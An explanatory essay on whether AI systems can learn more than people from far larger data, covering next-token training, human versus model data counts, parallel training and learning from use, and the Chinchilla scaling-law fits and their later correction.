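# Whether AI systems can learn from far more data than people can, and what that would enable

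## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Large AI models learn much of what they know from data that nobody prepared as lessons. Developers gather more web pages, books and computer code than a person could read in many lifetimes, and train a model to predict this material piece by piece. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT were first trained this way. Some researchers and forecasters expect that with more data, including kinds that people cannot read, AI systems will learn things that no human has taught them, and perhaps things that no human knows. That expectation rests on assumptions about data, machines and what a model can learn from prediction, and some of these are much better supported than others.

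### Training by prediction

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and they average about 0.8 of a word each in English. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what probabilities it returns for a given text. A large model has billions of parameters.

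Take the sentence "She took the kettle off the stove." The training program shows the model the first six words and hides the seventh. At the start of training the parameters hold random values, so the model spreads its probability more or less evenly over tens of thousands of tokens. Later on it might give "stove" 25 per cent, "heat" 20 per cent and "table" 10 per cent. The program then uncovers the real word and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. Counted in bits, the usual loss for a single token is

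loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 25 per cent costs 2 bits, 50 per cent costs 1 bit, and one in a thousand costs about 10.

An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for all the parameters at once, whether a small increase or decrease in each would lower the loss, and the program shifts each one slightly in that direction. This is called gradient descent. Afterwards the probability of "stove" may be slightly above 25 per cent, without anyone having written a rule about kettles. The program repeats the step across the whole collection of text. Every word in a sentence except the first serves as an exercise, since it can be predicted from the words before it.

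Developers call this first and broadest stage pretraining. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the system acts or answers, a person or a program scores the result, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), a draft paper on what AI suggests about human learning, points out how little information that score can carry. A chess program gets a score only at the end of a long game, for winning or losing, with no indication of which moves were good, whereas prediction gives a score at every token.

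The procedure also works on data other than words. Researchers call a kind of data, such as text, video, DNA sequences or sensor readings, a modality. Almost any modality offers something to predict, such as the next letter in a DNA sequence or the next reading in a thermometer log. For pictures, Rothschild describes a variant in which the program adds a known amount of random noise to an image and trains a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture.

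### The dispute over "unsupervised"

Many researchers call pretraining unsupervised learning, which means learning from data that nobody has labelled, usually by predicting hidden or later parts of it. In supervised learning, people first label the data with the right answers, for instance by marking thousands of photographs "cat" or "not cat". Rothschild, a philosopher, classes next-word prediction as supervised. He argues that the real next token serves as the label, and that training corrects the model against it just as it would against a human's "cat". The labels are already in the text, so people don't have to add them. His example of truly unsupervised learning is clustering, which sorts data into groups without a right answer to check against. In the same paper he also uses "self-supervised", a common compromise term.

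No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides describe the same procedure. Rothschild classifies methods by whether there is an answer to correct the model's guess, while common usage classifies them by whether a person had to provide that answer. The common usage is more relevant to whether AI can learn beyond its teachers, because labelling takes human time and labellers can mark only the distinctions they can see. The next token is already in the data, even when no labeller understands that data. But Rothschild's usage draws attention to a limit that is easy to miss when training is called "unsupervised". In text, the right answer is whatever somebody wrote, so every correction pulls the model towards human writing, including its mistakes.

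### Four premises and a conclusion

In the argument below, "structure" means any regularity that helps predict one part of the data from another, whether it is spelling or the physics behind a series of measurements.

1. AI systems can gain access to far more data than a person can.
2. They can process it.
3. Training by prediction extracts the structure in the data.
4. Some of that structure is unknown to people, or nobody ever taught it.

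So AI systems could come to know and do things that people have not taught them.

Each step answers to different evidence.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Access to more data | How much data can a person take in, and how much can an AI system? How much data is left to learn from? |
| 2. Ability to process it | How much can an AI system take in? Why do AI systems need so much more data than people? |
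| 3. Prediction extracts structure | What does more data buy? Does predicting data well mean understanding what produced them? |
| 4. Some structure is unknown or untaught | Can a system trained on human writing learn what its writers did not know? What have systems learned from data that people cannot read? |
| Conclusion | Do recent advances still come from unsupervised learning, or from other kinds of training? |

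Even if all the premises are true, a model that learns by prediction may learn only part of the structure in its data, and that part may include nothing people don't already know. Training tends to pick up frequent and simple regularities early. The regularities people have overlooked may well be rare, faint or complicated, so a model might learn them only late or never. Besides showing how much data a model can learn from, the argument therefore needs examples of models learning something people had missed.

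The fourth premise also groups patterns that people know in practice without being taught with patterns that nobody has noticed. English speakers say "a big red bus" and hardly ever "a red big bus", though few of them were taught adjective order. A model picks up the same habit from text, also without being taught the rule. But evidence that models learn adjective order does little to show that they would find a regularity in the human genome that no biologist has noticed.

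### Where the argument came from

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what a mind running on a computer might have over a human one. His list includes faster and more parallel hardware, the ability to rewrite its own algorithms, copying, quicker communication, freedom from some human biases, and new senses. It does not include access to more data. To explain what a new sense could be, Sotala started from human vision, which perceives a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light because it picks out what stays constant. Following a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he imagined a comparable sense for software, which would perceive two differently written programs for the same calculation as the same code. A mind with this sense would have concepts that people lack. Sotala was thinking of a module that somebody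 designs, whereas the argument from data depends on training producing such a module without a designer.

In a later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala addresses prediction directly. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will bring the greatest reward. By that definition, needing a lot of data is a weakness. He also presents the argument that prediction has hard limits, because small errors in measuring the weather grow over time and many kinds of forecast would need exponentially more measurements to reach further ahead. He replies that the existence of limits does not mean people are near them. That is right, but it only leaves open the possibility of better predictors and does not show that more data would produce them.

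According to Sotala's review of research on human expertise, practice without feedback teaches little, which helps explain why weather forecasters and chess masters become good at their work while stock brokers and clinical psychologists, on the whole, do not. An AI system trained by prediction gets feedback wherever the data record what happened next, but if nobody recorded the outcome, more of the same data would not supply it.

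The best-known argument for the third premise, that prediction extracts structure, appears in an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. In *The scaling hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argued that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Branwen relied partly on scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, its training data or its computing budget, but mainly on an account of what a model has to learn to keep lowering its loss.

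Branwen measures loss in bits per character of text. A predictor that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is common, "z" is rare, and spaces come every few letters lowers this to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together ("Jefferson" with "Washington") lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People given the same guessing task reach roughly 0.7. On Branwen's account, the remaining gap contains everything hard, including causes, common sense, who is alive and who is dead in a story, and what each guest at a dinner wants from the others. These things barely affect the average loss. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" beats one that chooses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the choice is rare and involves a single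 letter. Small improvements in loss can therefore correspond to large improvements in ability, and Branwen argues that a model can eliminate the last fraction of a bit only by understanding what the text is about.

Branwen argues that whether a model memorises its data or learns a general method depends on how much data there is. A network can store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method for adding would take up, so with little data memorising is easier. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and past some point the most compact way to predict the sums is to do arithmetic. If this is right, more data changes the kind of thing a model learns as well as how much it learns.

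Branwen had long found the argument too neat, "like a magic trick", and listed ways it could fail in practice. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The models might need to be absurdly large, or might keep learning surface facts and never anything deeper. GPT-3 persuaded him that scaling worked, and in 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that his own hypothesis "holds up", though GPT-3's success did not show how much text exists. In 2026, Rothschild cautioned that general-purpose networks trained on observations of moving bodies do not recover Newton's laws unless researchers add supports designed for that purpose.

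Branwen wants a model to extract the structure that people put into their writing, and his benchmark is how well a person predicts. His argument supports the idea of a machine that understands what people understand, but it does not by itself show that a machine could understand things people have never grasped.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took that further step in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a forecast published on 7 June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) extrapolated past rates of progress to a hypothetical model in 2030. He expected it to learn quickly by pooling what its many copies observe, at a rate he put at 2,500 human years of learning a day. He also expected developers to train it on kinds of data far from human experience, and named molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and brain scans as possibilities.

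Steinhardt gave two reasons why developers would turn to such data. The first is that it would make models more commercially useful. A model that handles both language and proteins can explain a protein to its user and edit it on request, and the same holds for medical data, engineering drawings and other data that large industries use. The second is that developers were starting to run out of text and would look for new data to keep gaining from scale. The largest sources he listed included astronomy, which he expected would soon produce exabytes a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and genomics, at around 0.1 exabytes a day.

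Steinhardt wrote that the resulting system might understand stars and genes much better than people do but still struggle with basic physical tasks. Data about handling objects are expensive to collect, and evolution has made people good at this kind of work, so human performance is hard to match. He gave only a 40 per cent chance that a general-purpose model of 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own.

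His two reasons make it likely that somebody will train models on genomes and telescope images, but they are much weaker evidence about what those models will learn. Exabytes measure storage, and a night of sky images may contain a lot of noise and repetition for every regularity worth learning. Concluding that a model trained on stars will understand them better than people do requires the third premise again, this time for data whose structure no human author has already put into words.

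### A weak reading and a strong one

The conclusion that AI systems could know things people have not taught them can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that a system could come to know more than any one person does. The strong reading is that it could come to know something no person knows.

The weak reading was probably true by 2023. That year, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from law and medicine to university physics and philosophy. Steinhardt judged that its breadth of knowledge probably exceeded that of any living human, even allowing for exam questions that had leaked into the training data. The result doesn't require unknown structure, because the facts were in books and on web pages. The first three premises are enough to explain how one system learned so many of them.

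No score on an exam of this kind can support the strong reading, because the examiners already had the answers. The strong reading requires a claim that nobody held before and a way to check it afterwards, either by an experiment that bears out a prediction or by a proof that others can follow. Steinhardt cites an early and modest case, in which Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to build a system that found and described several previously unknown patterns in large collections of text. This meets the strong reading taken literally, but the texts were in human language, and people with enough time and patience could have found the same patterns.

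Steinhardt forecast that the 2030 model would have a strong intuitive grasp of fields where people have little experience, "including forming concepts that we do not have". Even with unlimited time, a person would not find such concepts by reading the data page by page, and might not recognise them in a model that had them.

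## How much data can a person take in, and how much can an AI system?

The argument's first premise is that AI systems can gain access to far more data than a person can. For language, this is true by such a wide margin that the exact counts hardly matter. For data that reaches a person through the eyes and ears, the answer depends on what one counts. By one well-known calculation, a four-year-old has taken in more data than a large language model.

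### Counting words

Nobody has recorded every word a person hears while growing up, so researchers extrapolate from samples. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, estimated rough limits in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). At the upper end, people around a child say about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and some 200 million by age twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, and after ten to fifteen years the total could approach 400 million. Children who hear little speech get about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and 30 million by age twenty if they do not read.

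In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead starts by assuming that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, which gives a little over 200 million words by adulthood. The blog Educating Silicon estimates 150 million by age twenty. Even on the deliberately absurd assumption that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, the total by age four is only 105 million, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website.

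The recordings behind such figures are getting better. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, pooled more than 40,000 hours of sound from small recorders worn all day by children aged 2 to 48 months. Software counted vocalisations, or bursts of speech, from nearby adults and from the child. These counts do not convert directly into word totals. For every extra 100 adult vocalisations they heard an hour, children produced 27 more of their own. The amount of language a child hears may therefore matter for people too, although a talkative child may also draw more talk out of adults.

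The best-documented AI training sets belong to models whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The largest count here is 48 trillion tokens, reported for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of two models in the Chinese company Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Of these, 26 trillion are text and 22 trillion come from a second stage that mixes text with images, video and sound. The larger model, Pro, was trained on 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports "more than 32T" tokens for its V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 32 trillion for one version and 33 trillion for the other. The online *Synthetic pretraining tracker* collects developers' own statements, which for 2025 include about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.

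Developers disclose these counts, but outsiders cannot check them, and the units differ because each developer splits text into tokens in its own way. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model that is strong in Korean, gives a count of 12.5 trillion tokens. It says the same text would make more than 15 trillion tokens under the other methods it compares, because some of Motif's tokens span several words.

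Outsiders can only guess how much data many commercial models were trained on. Educating Silicon uses an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, counting two full passes over a collection of 6.5 trillion. Epoch AI called the figure speculative because it came from second-hand reports that OpenAI had not confirmed. Patel writes that the most capable models train on "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens, but he names no model at the upper end.

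Patel calls the gap between people and models "close to a million fold", which is the top of his own range. Compared with 200 million words, 20 trillion tokens is 100,000 times as much, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. The documented training sets give a similar spread once differences between people are included. Thirty trillion tokens are about 24 trillion words. That is 60,000 times what Frank's keenest reader has encountered by age twenty, 120,000 times Patel's 200 million, and 800,000 times the total for a person who grew up with little speech and no books. Both counts include repetition, since parents repeat phrases and developers train on some text more than once.

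So AI systems can learn from about 100,000 times as much language as a person can, and no plausible correction to either figure would reverse the comparison. People become fluent with far less data, for reasons that may include inherited brain structure, richer senses and conversation with adults.

### Counting what the senses take in

The best-known challenge to the first premise comes from Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who for years led AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds models for video and sensor data. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, compared a language model with a child of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second:

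16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

For a typical language model he assumed 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each:

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to finish that text, but the child has already taken in slightly more data than it contains. LeCun concludes that human-level AI will require data from the real world as well as text.

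The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each nerve fibre. Two years earlier, in slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) had assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and a smaller training set, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model. By 2026 the child's lead had fallen to about 20 per cent, partly because training sets had grown but mainly because LeCun had cut the rate per fibre to 1 byte a second. Halving that rate would put the model ahead. Stopping at age four, however, favours the model. By age twenty, someone awake for 16 hours a day from age four would have taken in about 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes at the 2026 rate, almost nine times as much as the model's training text.

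Raw bytes are a poor measure here, as they were for Steinhardt's sky images. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and a good compression program would store only the changes. Text also compresses, though less. Branwen's figure for human guessers suggests that English could shrink to less than a tenth of its stored size. If the data were counted after compression, the child's lead might well vanish.

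LeCun grants that video is more redundant than text but replies that learning by prediction needs exactly that redundancy, according to notes by the data scientist Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*. He has a point. A film of television static hardly compresses at all, because no dot gives any clue to the next one, and a learner would gain nothing from it. A film of falling stones compresses well because the stones all fall in the same way, and that regularity is what is worth learning. Compressed size can therefore be as misleading as raw size as a measure of how much there is to learn.

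The important quantity is a third one, the information that helps a learner predict something else, and nobody can measure it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google executive, LeCun illustrates it with the law that gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume. The law predicts the pressure well because it ignores the position and speed of each molecule, which make up almost all the information in the gas. Similarly, a model given video from a camera turning across a room can learn to predict that there will be more wall, but it cannot predict the pattern of the carpet, which accounts for most of the bytes.

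Text may compare more favorably than LeCun allows. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), the interviewer objected that language is already compressed, because people have put into words what they found worth saying. A sentence such as "glass breaks when you drop it" takes about thirty bytes and replaces many hours of watching. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive, that people handle objects using mental models that have little to do with words, and that intelligence needs some contact with a physical or simulated reality. He acknowledged that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about this. The two positions are partly compatible, because a sentence can hold more useful information per byte than video even though much of what a child knows about balancing a cup is never put into words.

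The choice of unit can change the result by a factor of thousands. Patel estimates all human sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and finds that models still take in far more. Spread over 105,000 waking hours, 100 billion tokens come to about 260 a second. LeCun counts 2 million bytes a second from the optic nerves alone, so each of Patel's tokens would have to represent more than 7,000 bytes of visual data. Neither count is wrong, because Patel counts roughly as a developer would when converting pictures into a modest number of tokens, while LeCun counts the signal before any of it is discarded. Units also differ among AI systems, so Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) compares them only within one kind of data, using words for language, images for vision and timesteps for games.

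LeCun's calculation also compares a child's eyes with a machine that only reads, but AI systems can learn from video too. In the same Brown lecture, he reports that V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from unlabelled video, trained on a million hours of it, about 60 times the waking life of his four-year-old. He adds that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. The model's video differs in kind from what the child sees, because it consists of clips from thousands of cameras, while the child has one continuous view that changes when the child moves its head or knocks something over. But as a claim about access to data, the first premise holds for sight as well as for words, provided that developers train on video at this scale.

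### The evidence from blind and deafblind people

The great volume of visual data does not seem to be what makes people intelligent. Patel points out that blind and deaf people may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. LeCun's calculation counts only data from the optic nerves, so someone blind from birth would score zero on it but still grow up to understand objects, other people, causes and jokes. People born deafblind also lack nearly all the remaining sensory data, yet they learn language and learn about the world, mainly through touch.

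Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than his figure of 200 million words, and that this is enough for them too.

The objection is strong against the claim that the volume of data explains human intelligence, but weaker against LeCun's broader view that a mind needs contact with the world. A blind child reaches for things, drops them, bumps into tables and hears people react, and a deafblind child still pushes against objects and feels them push back. The evidence rules out the idea that any particular sense or number of bytes is necessary. Patel gives no test results for general intelligence and relies on what most people would accept about blind and deaf people they know, which seems enough for his point.

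A blind person can learn from books that ripe tomatoes are red, but cannot sort tomatoes by colour. If machines are similar, giving a language model video or telescope images might extend its knowledge in those areas without improving its general reasoning.

The main counts, with what each one takes for granted:

| Learner | Amount | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age 5, speech heard | 6 to 60 million words | Frank: 100,000 to 1 million words a month |
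| Person to age 20, speech heard | 30 to 200 million words | Frank: same monthly rates, no reading |
| Keen reader to age 20 | up to about 400 million words | Frank: two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years |
| Person to adulthood, heard and read | about 200 million words | Patel: 2,000 words an hour |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48 trillion tokens | Disclosed in *MiMo-V2.6*; 22 trillion are from the mixed-media stage |
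| DeepSeek V4 | 32 to 33 trillion tokens | Disclosed by DeepSeek as "more than 32T"; exact figures from The Decoder |
| GPT-4 | 13 trillion tokens | Unconfirmed estimate, cited by Educating Silicon; assumes text seen twice |
| Frontier models in general | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Patel's estimate; no model named |
| Child to age 4, through the eyes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes | LeCun, 2026: 1 byte a second per nerve fibre |
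| Same child, earlier estimate | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | LeCun, 2024: 10 bytes a second per nerve fibre |
| Typical language model | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | LeCun, 2026: 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Person to adulthood, all senses | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Patel; conversion from senses to tokens not explained |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 million hours of video | LeCun; hours, so not comparable with bytes or tokens |

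### How one model learns from many streams at once

No single processor could work through 48 trillion tokens in a reasonable time. Developers spread the work over thousands of processors, and the way they do it gives AI systems an advantage that people lack. In the simplest arrangement, every processor holds the same copy of the model. The program deals out a different portion of text to each one. Each processor then runs backpropagation on its own portion and gets a gradient, which lists how the loss depends on each parameter. The processors exchange their lists and average them, and all copies make the same adjustment:

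new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the n processors. When the portions are the same size, the average equals the gradient that a single processor would compute from all the text together. After the update the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from every portion, though it processed only one. A thousand students who each read a different book cannot combine what they learned this way, because they have to tell each other about the books in words, one at a time.

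The exchange involves a lot of data, because a large model has billions of parameters and every processor must send a number for each one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one way to halve this traffic for much of the model. The processors round their gradients to a coarser format before sending them, then add them up in a finer format so that the rounding errors do not accumulate.

The batch size is the amount of data used for one update, which is a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Arcee AI, an American developer, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens and at one point raised the batch size to about 134 million tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is roughly 107 million words per update, or half of what Patel's adult has heard and read since birth.

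Larger batches eventually stop paying. A gradient from a few sentences is a poor guide, since it reflects whatever those sentences happened to be about. Averaging over more text cancels out the accidents and leaves the direction that would improve predictions in general. Once that direction is clear, more text only confirms it, much as an opinion poll gains little from its second million respondents. Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2018) described the trade-off with a formula:

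progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + B_c / B)

B is the batch size and B_c is the critical batch size. When B is a tenth of B_c, an update achieves 9 per cent of the greatest progress a single update could make. At B_c it achieves 50 per cent, and at ten times B_c it achieves 91 per cent. Below the critical size, doubling the number of processors nearly doubles the speed of learning. Far above it, using ten times the data in each update adds almost no progress, and the only way to learn faster is to make more updates one after another. The critical size tends to rise during training, because the easy improvements come first and the remaining ones are harder to distinguish from chance variation in the data. This may be one reason developers raise the batch size partway through, as Arcee did.

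### Steinhardt's 2,500 years a day

In his estimate for 2030, Steinhardt applies the same mechanism to models in use. Millions of copies would talk to people, and each would compute a gradient from what it encountered. A central server would then average the gradients and send the result to every copy. Steinhardt credits Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, with first making this argument to him.

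Steinhardt estimated the number of copies in two ways. First, he expected that the computing power used to train such a model would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training took 1.2 years, the developer would have enough processors to run 1.5 million copies at once. Second, he started from the number of people using ChatGPT, which was about 13 million a day in January 2023. If each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, that made some 50,000 person-days of text each day. A service with twenty times as many users would reach a million. A million days is about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt gives as 2,500. His range for the years of work, 400,000 to 10 million, would put the result between about 900 and 23,000 years of work a day.

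Steinhardt defines human speed as 380 words a minute, around the clock, so one of his years is about 200 million words. This happens to be Patel's figure for everything a person hears and reads before adulthood. At 2,500 years a day, a model would take in about 500 billion words daily, or a little over 600 billion tokens, and would get through MiMo-V2.6-Flash's 48 trillion tokens in eleven weeks. This is necessarily an ordinary speed for a training run, because Steinhardt's first calculation starts from the computing power of one. His forecast is new in that the data would come from fresh experience instead of a fixed collection.

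The critical batch size does not rule the forecast out either. A developer that split a day's 600 billion tokens into batches as large as Arcee's could make more than 4,000 updates, or about one every 20 seconds. Steinhardt argued that batches of millions were already routine and did little harm to learning.

A model learns much less than a person would from the same amount of experience. If a model needs 100,000 times as many words as a person to reach the same level, then 2,500 years of experience a day is equivalent to one year of human learning every 40 days. This correction is crude and probably too harsh, because the factor of 100,000 describes learning language and everything else from scratch, while a trained model already has a great deal to build on. Still, a model with "2,500 years of learning" should not be assumed to know what a person would know after 2,500 years.

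### Learning from use in practice

Fleets of self-driving cars are the closest existing example of what Steinhardt describes, because the cars can learn from each other's near misses more directly than human drivers do. If one car encounters a mattress on the motorway, it can send the recording to the company, which can train the next version of the software on it and install that version in every car.

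The fleets also show how little a machine may learn from each hour of driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. With some 80,000 waking hours by age sixteen, this would mean between 80 million and 800 million hours of driving. Patel cites no mileage for either company, and miles driven would overstate what the software learned from, since a company has no reason to train on every hour of empty road. Pooling has made up for slow learning in this case, but it required a very large fleet.

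Language models have more users than any fleet has cars, but developers don't usually build them to learn from their users. DeepSeek trained V4 on a collected body of text, put it through further training, and published the finished parameters. Anyone who downloads the model runs a fixed copy, and using that copy doesn't change the others. A company that runs its model on its own computers could collect users' conversations and train the model on them, but it would still face several obstacles to making the model learn continuously.

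One obstacle to updating a model continually is forgetting. Training on new data changes the same parameters that store old knowledge. If this week's conversations are mostly about spreadsheets, the training loss doesn't rise when the model's Portuguese gets worse, so nothing prevents the updates from damaging it. The standard remedy is to mix older data in with the new, which works reasonably well but means the model has to keep retraining on old material to learn anything new. A developer also has to test each version before releasing it to millions of users, which is difficult if the model changes every 20 seconds.

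Privacy limits what data a company may use. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and their employers' plans, and a model that learns from one person's conversation might repeat part of it to someone else. Developers have avoided similar material before. Educating Silicon estimates that stored private messages and emails hold far more text than the public web, but calls them "clearly off limits" to responsible companies. It also notes reports that Meta used no data from its users for Llama 3.

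Conversations also often end before it is clear whether the model was right. Someone might ask how to fix a leaking tap, thank the model and leave without reporting whether the repair worked. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun notes that a program can sometimes check an answer by running code or verifying a proof, but more often a person has to judge it. He says that paying experts to cover the endless variety of questions becomes "ridiculously expensive".

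A million conversations contain far fewer than a million different experiences, because many users ask for the same recipe, the same cover letter or help with the same homework. In the formula for the critical batch size, near-copies enlarge the batch without making the average much more accurate, so the useful number of parallel streams is smaller than the number of users. Short parallel streams also miss results that take time to appear. A doctor who treats a patient in January can see by March whether the treatment worked, and change the next one. A million copies of an AI system that each work for one day gather more cases than that doctor will in a thirty-year career, but none of them follows a patient long enough to learn whether such a treatment worked.

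## What does more data buy?

More training data lowers a model's loss, and for text, researchers can predict roughly by how much. Each addition helps less than the last. By the best-known formula, training on ten times more text removes about half of the loss caused by having too little data. It is harder to predict how the lower loss will affect the model's abilities. For data other than text, researchers have to measure the relationship between data and loss again.

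### Measuring a scaling law

Training a large model costs too much to repeat with different amounts of text. Researchers instead train many small models with different numbers of parameters and amounts of text, and record the final loss of each. They then fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of larger runs.

The formula usually contains a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts part of the loss by the same proportion. If ten times as much data halves that part, the next tenfold increase halves it again. Going from 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion therefore reduces it by the same proportion as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, but takes a thousand times as much new text.

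In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models follows power laws over a wide range of sizes. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more text. Based on these results, Kaplan's team advised that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years developers built models of 175 billion to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

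Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text.

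Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the schedule for the step size. Developers shrink the step size as training goes on, so that the last updates make only fine adjustments. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter one. But a model halfway through a long schedule has not yet had its fine adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had been short from the start. According to Hoffmann's team, this helped make model size look more important than it was. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trends among very small models changed at larger sizes.

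Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text with the same amount of computing as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

### The Chinchilla formula

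One of the three methods in the Chinchilla paper fits this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because a writer could often have chosen a different next word. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, N, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited amount of training data, D. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B determine how large they are to begin with.

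Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They used natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For Chinchilla itself the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The data term contributes 0.163 to Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. Ten times as much text would shrink that term to 0.086, since 10^0.28 is about 1.9, and would lower the total loss to 1.86, or by 4 per cent. Halving the data term would take 2^(1/0.28), or about twelve, times as much text.

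These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the original results, so they reconstructed them from a chart in the original paper. They converted each dot's position into a model size and a computing budget, and its colour into a loss. The published formula fitted the resulting 240 usable runs badly. Its margin of error was also suspiciously small, since it would have required some 600,000 training runs.

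There were two causes. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters with hundreds of billions of tokens. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
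| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Ten times more data divides the data term by | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 12 times more | 6.7 times more |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part of it due to limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Fall in Chinchilla's loss with ten times more data | 4.0% | 2.2% |

The two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but differ on how much of it more data could remove. With the corrected constants, the data term shrinks faster, but it starts out less than half as large because more of the loss is irreducible in the corrected fit. Ten times more text therefore lowers the loss by about half as much as it would under the original constants. The corrected constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give β a standard error of 0.02, and within one standard error of their estimate, halving the data term takes between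 about 6 and 7.4 times as much data.

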